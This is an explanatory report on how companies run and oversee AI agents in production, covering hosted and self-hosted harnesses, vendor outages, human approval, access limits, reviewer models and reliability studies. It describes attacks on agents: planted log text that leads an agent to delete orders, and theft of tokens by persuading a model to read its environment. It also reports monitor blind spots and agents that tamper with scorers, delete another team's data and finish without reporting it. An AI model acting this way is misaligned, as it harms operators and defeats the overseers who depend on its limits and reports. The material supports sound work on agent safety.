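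Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, makes a broader case against relying on the model maker. It argues that companies will use several makers' models and need one place to control access for all of them. It also objects to a model provider acting as the main security auditor of its own agents. And it warns that a company that manages agents only through OpenAI's platform, Frontier, won't see agents its staff build elsewhere. OpenAI responds that Frontier uses open standards and accepts agents of any origin. Okta counters that the platform works best with OpenAI's own products, which could be true even if it accepts other agents.

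Okta ends its article by offering its own product as the neutral layer. A company that moved every agent's permissions to that product would depend on Okta instead, and an outage at Okta could stop agents from every vendor at once.

The concern about auditing still applies. If the shop's agent deleted the pending orders, the main record would come from the company whose model made the mistake. Even if nobody falsified the log, it may lack a detail that the vendor never thought to record. Anthropic lets customers export the log to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard. This gives the shop a copy that the vendor can't delete, but the vendor's harness still writes the original. Independent evidence has to come from the systems the agent acts on. For example, the order database can record which credential deleted which rows, whatever harness sent the command.

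### What self-hosting and open code change

The first response to these worries was the self-hosted sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. But The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* points out that orchestration stays on Anthropic's servers. The session history stays there too, so self-hosting the sandbox does little about lock-in or auditing.

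Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) goes much further. Since November 12, customers in a private beta have been able to run the whole service themselves, including the harness and the credentials. Session history is in the customer's own database, so the customer holds the original log. This largely answers the complaint about history.

Only the model remains outside the customer's network. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that the customer can use Anthropic or any other provider for the model. Anthropic's own wording is narrower and says the customer can choose whether to send "requests to Claude" to Anthropic, to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or to the customer's own gateway. That choice protects the customer from a dispute with one cloud company, but the model is the same in each case. Vonk's *Self-hosted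 Managed Agents* (2026) argues more generally that self-hosting means little until one knows exactly what one is hosting.

Self-hosting also brings back much of the work that the hosted service was supposed to remove. The customer now runs the server, the database and the firewall rules that limit which hosts an agent can reach, according to *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers also apparently have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report in The New Stack cited in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026). A bank with engineers on duty all night can do that, but a company with only one on-call engineer might lose most of the eight hours if the message arrives while that engineer is asleep.

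OpenAI replies that the harness behind the Agents API is open source. Developers can read how it handles context and tool calls, and a company could run the Codex harness itself if OpenAI raised its prices or closed the service. That protection is useful, but it covers only the code, not the sessions stored at OpenAI. OpenAI also tunes the harness for its own models.

### Data that the vendor keeps

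Some companies' data rules prevent them from using hosted agent infrastructure, regardless of concerns about lock-in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists which products qualify for zero data retention. The ordinary API for single model calls qualifies, but the hosted version of Managed Agents doesn't, because it stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them. The design requires this storage so that a new harness can continue an existing session.

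The hosted service also falls outside Anthropic's arrangement for HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. A hospital with the right agreement can't send patient data through Managed Agents, but it can send the data through its own loop around the ordinary API, as long as it avoids features the agreement doesn't cover.

The self-hosted version can qualify for zero retention because the customer stores the transcripts, but the choice of model may rule it out. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorizes an exception. The same requirement applies to a home-built harness that calls these models. A newer arrangement lets eligible customers keep the safety data in their own storage instead, but Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't support it. Under any arrangement, Anthropic may keep a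 session for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

The case for a separate harness is strong where the law or a contract forbids the vendor from storing transcripts. Elsewhere, stored transcripts may be a reason to buy the vendor's service, because companies need them to investigate incidents.

### When the platform is down

On November 11, 2026, at 22:50 UTC, OpenAI reported that users couldn't start new runs of its Workspace Agents, a separate product from the Agents API. The fault lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to *OpenAI outage* (2026) by APIStatus.watch, which tracks OpenAI's status page. In Paris, it lasted from 11:50 p.m. until after 9:30 a.m., so an agent scheduled for 2 a.m. would not have started. OpenAI posted a message when the investigation began and did not post another until the fault was over. That outage alone would keep the product's availability over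 90 days below 99.6%.

The tracker counted 61 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, 10 of them major or critical, with a typical length of 1 hour and 34 minutes. The count includes problems with all of OpenAI's services, such as ChatGPT logins, so it is a poor measure of how often hosted agents fail. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) does record degraded performance on December 4. OpenAI cautions that its availability figures are averages across customers and models, and that an individual customer's experience may differ.

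A company with its own harness might have kept working through the November outage, since OpenAI reported a problem with starting agent runs and didn't mention the models. But it would have had its own breakdowns at other times, as Every did. When the model itself is unavailable, an independent harness helps only if it can switch to another maker's model, as AWS's can. Even then, the prompts, tools and compaction settings may suit the first model better than the second, for the same reasons that Anthropic's context resets stopped making sense. A company that relies on switching has to test the second model regularly, which adds to the upkeep that hosted services are supposed to reduce.

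The shop can protect itself more cheaply against a platform that doesn't respond by having its own program phone the engineer if no session has started two minutes after an alert.

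## Four views on how to keep a production agent under control

The shop has to decide what its agent may do between the alert and nine in the morning, whoever runs the harness. Engineers and researchers give four main answers. The agent can do a little at a time and leave the decisions to a person. It can work alone, but with access to only a few things. It can have broad access if the model is capable and a second model checks its actions. Or it can make changes freely as long as staff can reverse them. Few people hold only one of these views, but each leads to a noticeably different agent.

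### Short tasks and human decisions

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps because a single early error could force a restart. A person who catches an error after a few steps loses only those steps. The person may also know things that aren't in the logs, such as that customers have already paid for the pending orders.

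In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that most companies they studied worked roughly this way in 2025. Between April and November they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. Their online survey drew 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilots. Of these deployed agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The paper also reports that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" to judge whether an agent's output is correct.

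Every question was optional, so only 60 of the 86 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The evaluation question also allowed several answers, and 52% said they used a model as a judge, so the 74% who use human evaluation may not all use it as their main method.

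The sample was not random either. The researchers began with contacts at large technology companies and used early interviews to help choose later ones. They advertised the survey at agent events, in a Berkeley online course and on social media. People who follow these channels may well run more advanced agents than most companies. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

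The interviews give more detail on why teams set these limits. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Such a system is partly a workflow by Schluntz and Zhang's definition, so some of the low step counts probably come from simpler products than the shop's agent. The agent most similar to the shop's diagnoses outages, writes bug reports and proposes fixes for engineers to carry out. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox, with automated checks before anything reaches production.

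Teams told the researchers that they accept less capable agents in return for control. Some also keep using old models because newer ones break the prompts and checks they have built. The paper concludes that human involvement may "endure as a deliberate design principle" even as models improve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, defend human oversight but ask for more than an approval button. They argue that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to judge the actions while the agent runs. But they also think that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention and skill the job requires. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help a supervisor catch up, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills fresh.

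Waiting for a person also prolongs outages. At the rate in OpenAI's sample incident, 782 failed checkouts a minute, a shop that needs twenty minutes to wake an engineer and explain the fault loses more than 15,000 checkouts. A delay of minutes hardly matters when agents work in the background, as they can at 15 of the 20 interviewed teams.

### How practice changed in 2026

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since surpassed. Later surveys suggest that people still check much of what agents do, while many companies now let agents take some actions on their own.

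Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on almost a million tool calls by the company's API customers. About 73% of the calls appeared to come from agents with a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude classified the calls individually, so it could have missed a later review in a customer's own system.

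Other surveys from the first half of the year also found few fully independent agents. *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey by the software vendor Nylas, found that only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. Salivio's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that most organizations in a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers still limited their agents' autonomy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, a monitoring software vendor, in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions.

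Surveys from the autumn produced different figures from Nylas', mostly because the survey questions were different. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. A company that lets an agent restart a server without asking, but requires approval for refunds, belongs both to Zorz's 70% and to the 96% of Nylas' teams that require some approval.

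*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a move back toward human review between two VentureBeat surveys that asked the same question. In July, 75% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents said they allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone, or were building toward it within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The surveys reached different groups of volunteers, with 140 respondents in August, so part of the change probably reflects who answered. However, the drop also appeared among the people with the final say on AI purchases.

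More software practitioners now set an agent's limits in advance than watch each step. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 50.5% of survey respondents said they set guardrails before the agent starts, and 30.8% said they review its changes step by step.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

The main attraction of restricting access is that nobody has to predict which mistake the model will make. If the shop's agent cannot delete orders, it matters much less whether it misread the log, lost an instruction during compaction or followed text that an attacker planted. The restriction also works the same way at any hour.

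Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account" (a login that a program uses). Under their approach, the shop can write a rule against deleting orders, but it must also enforce the rule through permissions and independent checks "that the agent cannot waive".

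Anthropic applied the same principle to credentials in Managed Agents. In the abandoned single-container design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic's "structural fix" was to put the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. For a code repository, the service uses the token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then send and receive code without handling it. For MCP tools, a separate proxy program receives the agent's request, fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the call.

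The agent can still misuse a tool without seeing the token, so the shop also has to choose the agent's tools carefully. Six teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* give their agents read-only access. Another team puts its own simplified interface between the agent and the production tools. Another gives its agent the same permissions as the user it works for, but reports that the agent can get around them when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

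Restricting access also makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't write to the database can't repair a fault there, even if it diagnoses the fault correctly.

### Trained judgement, checked by another model

A fixed permission doesn't change with circumstances. A database credential that lets an agent clear a table of temporary data, which could end an outage, may also let it clear the orders table. A capable model can often tell these actions apart, and a second model can check every action within seconds, at any hour. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell such models, have built products on this idea.

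Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. Its main evidence comes from Claude Code, where experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

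However, the figures on interruptions come from people sitting at a computer. The shop's engineer is asleep and can't interrupt, so a model has to do the checking.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that can block an agent's actions. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to allow an action, and text that an attacker planted in a log doesn't reach the reviewer directly. If a shop's agent tried to delete several hundred orders after an alert about server errors, the reviewer would see a destructive command that nobody had asked for and should block it. The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found an order number in the database or made it up.

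When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person. In runs with no person to ask, the program ends instead, and the shop's own software would have to call the engineer.

OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says the reviewer makes OpenAI more confident about running long tasks with nobody approving actions as they happen.

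Even so, Anthropic calls its reviewer "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the shop's order database seems to be a clear example of such infrastructure.

### Failures that stay small

An agent that acts often enough will eventually do something harmful, even if each action is very likely to be safe. If one action in a thousand does damage and the agent takes 50 actions a night, its operator should expect damage about once every 20 nights. Better models and reviewers make damage less frequent, but the operator still needs a plan for when something goes wrong.

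Reliability engineers have long taken this approach to machines. Pan, Hong and Xie want failures of AI systems to remain "detectable, bounded in severity, and recoverable". For any claim that a system is reliable, they first require its owner to define what counts as a failure, state the conditions under which the claim holds, and collect evidence under those conditions. The shop's definition would have to include deleting orders, even when the error rate falls afterwards. If the shop changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to test the affected parts again, because the old evidence may no longer apply. They count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks grounds for a decision and hands the problem to a person.

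Companies already choose tasks partly on this basis. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026), in *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, describe interviews for the OECD with practitioners at 25 organizations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and they deployed agents mostly where staff could check the results and "the costs of errors are bounded or reversible".

For example, the shop's agent might try a new setting on one server before changing the other seven, or its deletion tool might handle at most ten orders at a time and hide them instead of erasing them. Such measures limit the damage whatever caused the mistake, but they don't help much once an email has reached a customer or a password has leaked.

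Companies seem to be better at recording what agents do than at recovering from their mistakes. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals from late 2025, nearly 89% had tools for observing their agents. A year later, only 6% of 1,754 business and government leaders said they had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. In the same survey, 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions. EY's standard is much stricter than LangChain's, and the respondents hold different jobs, so the gap is smaller than the percentages suggest.

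### Four versions of the 2 a.m. agent

A shop that followed only one of these views might set up its agent as follows.

| | Human decisions | Limited access | Trained judgement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Logs, and a form for proposing a fix | Logs, a restart tool and a tool that restores the previous release | Logs, restarts, releases and the order database | The same systems, through tools that first copy whatever they change |
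| How the rollback happens | The engineer wakes up, reads the proposal and presses the button | The agent does it alone | The agent does it once a reviewer model allows it | The agent tries it on one server and continues if errors fall |
| What happens if the agent wants to delete the pending orders | The engineer refuses | The agent has no tool for it | The reviewer model blocks it, because nobody asked for a deletion | The orders disappear, and staff restore them in the morning |
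| When the engineer has to get up | For every proposed change | When the fix needs access that the agent lacks | When the reviewer model keeps blocking the agent | When a check fails after a change |
| How it could still go wrong | The engineer approves the deletion half asleep | The previous release can't read the current database | Both models mistake the orders for test data | Customers receive cancellation emails before anyone restores the orders |

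Three of the four designs can get the shop running again within minutes, without waking anyone. The fourth, in which the agent waits for human decisions, is slower, but it is the only one where someone who knows the business looks at the rollback before it happens.

### Where the views part

In practice most organizations mix these designs. According to OpenAI's documentation, for example, Auto-review keeps the sandbox's limits in place and has a model review only the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, in which the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

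A harness makes such mixtures easy to build. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on the software around models, describes autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool. The shop's agent could be allowed to restart servers freely, required to ask before a rollback and denied access to the orders. Choosing the settings is harder, and 45% of respondents in a Dynatrace survey cited difficulty defining when agents may act alone and when they need approval as an obstacle.

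The four views differ on what an agent may do unattended. Someone who relies on human decisions would let it read logs and write proposals overnight, but little else. Someone who relies on access limits would let it do anything its permissions allow, and someone who relies on recovery would let it do anything staff can undo. Supporters of trained judgement would allow the most, because they expect the model to recognize dangerous cases itself.

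In 2025, many agents worked with much less autonomy than their models could have handled. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think engineers chose this deliberately because they value control, and may continue to do so. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic's reading is better if agents rarely fail when given more autonomy, but the engineers were right to be cautious if agents then fail in ways that a ten-step limit would have caught.

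The views also differ over which safeguard to rely on when the others fail. Suppose an attacker's text in the log leads the agent to treat the pending orders as test data, the reviewer model lets the deletion through, and the sleepy engineer approves it. The orders are then safe only if the agent lacks permission to delete them or the shop can restore them. If instead an administrator has mistakenly given the agent too much access and the last usable backup is a week old, the shop has to rely on the model, its reviewer or the engineer to stop the deletion. A shop with a limited budget has to decide which of these safeguards to build most carefully and test most often.

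That decision depends on five questions:

1. **Are more capable agents also more reliable?** If they are, limits that made sense for the models of 2025 may now cost more than they save. If not, a better model may only make the agent's mistakes harder to notice.
2. **Can people catch mistakes by approving actions?** Waking the engineer is worth the delay only if the engineer refuses the bad requests.
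3. **Do limits on access hold when an agent disregards its instructions?** An agent that finds another credential, or a second route to the database, can get past a limit that looked complete on paper.
4. **Can software spot a bad action in time?** A reviewer model has to recognize the deletion before it happens, and a monitor that raises the alarm afterwards has to do so before the damage spreads.
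5. **Can staff undo a wrong action?** Restoring hidden orders may take a few minutes, but a refund, a message or a leaked password can't be taken back in the same way.

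## Whether more capable agents are more reliable

People who rely on an agent's trained judgement expect to loosen its limits as models improve. That makes sense only if better models also fail less often, less erratically and less harmfully. A typical benchmark score doesn't show whether they do, because it measures the average success rate on a single attempt. The online shop's agent gets one attempt at each outage. That attempt can take dozens of steps, and the shop needs it to go well every time.

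### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For 100 steps, the chance is 37%.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent that should finish 99 out of 100 long tasks can therefore afford only about one error in ten thousand steps.

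The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents don't fit these assumptions. An agent can try something else when a step goes wrong, as the one in Bhat's tutorial apparently did after its first edit. If an agent repaired nine out of ten of its errors, a success rate of 99% per step would effectively become 99.9%, and it would finish 90% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. But an agent can only repair errors it can detect. A mistyped command returns an error message, but deleting the pending orders makes the error rate fall, which looks like success.

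Errors also cluster. If the agent mistakes the pending orders for the cause of the outage, most of its later steps will be wrong too, because they follow from the diagnosis. Clustering can make long tasks more likely to succeed than the table suggests. An agent that misreads one alert in five and otherwise makes no mistakes succeeds 80% of the time, whether the task takes 20 steps or 100.

When errors cluster, second attempts and second opinions help less. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts doesn't give the reliability of the whole. If an agent and its checker each miss 10% of bad diagnoses, together they miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but may miss the full 10% when they make the same mistakes.

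### Once in several tries, or every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries.

A developer with a coding assistant may only need it to succeed once in several attempts, because the developer can run it eight times, keep the version that passes the tests and discard the rest. A shop whose agent acts on its live system can't discard a bad attempt. Scores that count the best of several attempts are therefore of little use for judging production agents, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds on every attempt.

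The 43% again depends on the assumption that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. Another agent with the same average might handle nine kinds of outage perfectly and always fail on the tenth. The shop would much prefer this second agent, because the staff could find out which outages it can't handle and send those to the engineer.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

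Average accuracy can't tell these two agents apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure the difference. They work at Princeton and took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't accept a good average as proof that a system is safe to use. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

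- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task under the same conditions, and whether it takes similar steps at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

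The most important measure of consistency is outcome consistency. The researchers run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. In the paper's example, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. An agent that approved all five requests or denied all five would score 1. The researchers designed the formula to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so a high score is desirable only if the agent is also accurate.

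The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, with eight minor violations and two severe ones. The average severity is 0.4, and the safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96.

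This score can hide how severe an agent's violations were, which is what the shop most needs to know. An agent with sixteen minor violations in 100 tasks scores 0.96, and so does an agent with four severe ones. The first might have sent sixteen customers slightly wrong delivery dates, while the second might have deleted orders on four nights. Rabanser and colleagues recognize a similar problem with averages and leave safety out of their overall score, which is the mean of the other three dimensions.

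They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

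Each agent ran every task five times. The team also reran the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and faults such as timeouts and server errors injected into tool calls at a rate of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged which rules the agent had broken.

### What two years of better models changed

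Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed a task that they had solved on another run. They mostly chose the same kinds of actions each time but took them in a different order. In an outage, an agent that rolls back a release and then restarts the servers probably fixes the fault, but one that restarts first may see errors fall for an hour and stop without rolling back the release. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

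Rewording the request made some models perform much worse, mainly on GAIA. The rewordings kept the meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users type. This sensitivity matters more for an agent that takes requests from staff in a chat than for one that gets alerts from a monitoring program, which uses the same wording every time.

Most models coped well with failing tools, though the test may have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about one fault in ten would get past all three retries. If the experiments followed this code, agents saw an error in roughly 2% of their tool calls, which is probably less than they would see during a real outage.

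The results on confidence are mixed. Newer models, especially Claude models, give estimates closer to their actual success rates, although on τ-bench every model was still overconfident. But an accurate average doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help decide when to call an engineer. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones had not improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. On τ-bench it had generally improved, but from a low level. For most models, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

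On τ-bench, recent models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models followed the rules best. Severe violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Objections to the study

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Neither includes an outage, and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4% of the result. Each task was also run only five times. An agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts should score 0 for outcome consistency, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. Small differences between low scores therefore mean little. Agents may be less consistent in practice than the study found, because the team turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, and companies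 often leave it on.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark. A different harness can change a model's accuracy substantially, as Anthropic's BrowseComp test with Claude Opus 4.6 showed. It might also raise consistency, for example by making the agent check the error rate before it reports success. They acknowledge this limitation and plan to test Claude Code and Codex. Until then, their results are about particular combinations of model and harness.

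The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and their makers have since released better ones. The slow trend over 24 months is some reason to expect slow progress afterwards, but a jump is still possible.

A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate study, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds must be consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

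Their reply seems right for hard tasks but too strong for easy ones. By their own formula, an agent that succeeds in 95% of all runs can't score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, and at 99% it can't score below 0.96. A good model may already succeed this often at restarting a server or summarizing a log, in which case a separate consistency score adds little. But even 99% accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show how the agent would handle a reworded request, or whether the remaining 1% consists of unanswered alerts or deleted orders.

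### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. A model gets full credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and repeated runs.

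The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every question family at least once in four tries. When consistent success was required, the five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). In a comparison of 12 of the models, each solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once, but the least consistent solved only 18.6% every time.

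These results partly support the view that better models are more reliable, because the model with the highest consistent score also had the smallest gap between its best and its consistent performance. The Princeton team found no such advantage for large models, but the two studies measure consistency differently. A model that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent by the Princeton formula, but Kelly and colleagues count that as a failure. The shop needs consistent success, so the exam's measure suits it better.

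The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong in four tries. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An agent that reads logs as text would avoid most of these errors, though one that looks at a picture of an error graph might not. Models also give a single answer to each question, without tools or a harness, so the exam doesn't measure how errors build up over a long run.

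Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's index of capabilities. This is evidence that the best models still fall short on ordinary tasks, though not necessarily because they are inconsistent.

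### Longer tasks at a given success rate

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate, so it is always shorter.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The previous records were 1 hour and 50 minutes and 20 minutes, respectively, so both rose by about a quarter. This suggests that the length of task a model can do fairly reliably grows along with the length it can do half the time.

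Later models had much longer horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The uncertainty for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Measurement was still a problem in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities of public models as growing fast and harder to measure.

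If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. These estimates may be optimistic, because the same rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, while METR measured 25 minutes. Some short tasks were evidently hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length.

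Statisticians trust the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

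As models become able to complete longer tasks, how often they fail at a company depends on which tasks it gives them. If the company gives every new model the same twenty-minute job, failures should become rarer. If it always gives the newest model the longest job that the model can usually finish, failures may stay as common as before, and each one can do damage for longer before anyone checks.

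### Failing a task and breaking a rule

Higher task success scores are weak evidence that agents break fewer rules. An agent that can't find the cause of an outage and wakes the engineer breaks no rule, but it is scored as a failure. If it instead got the checkout working by deleting the pending orders, it would break a rule and might still be scored as a success.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures cheating separately from other rule-breaking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that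 several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and then finished without filing a report.

The results for 20 models, published in December 2026, differ enormously. These are five of them:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
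| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra are dated one day apart, yet Neon cheated ten times as often. Differences this large between models from the same month suggest that how a company trains its models matters a great deal, and that a business can't infer an agent's conduct from how new its model is. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so the low scores are less likely to come from memorized tests.

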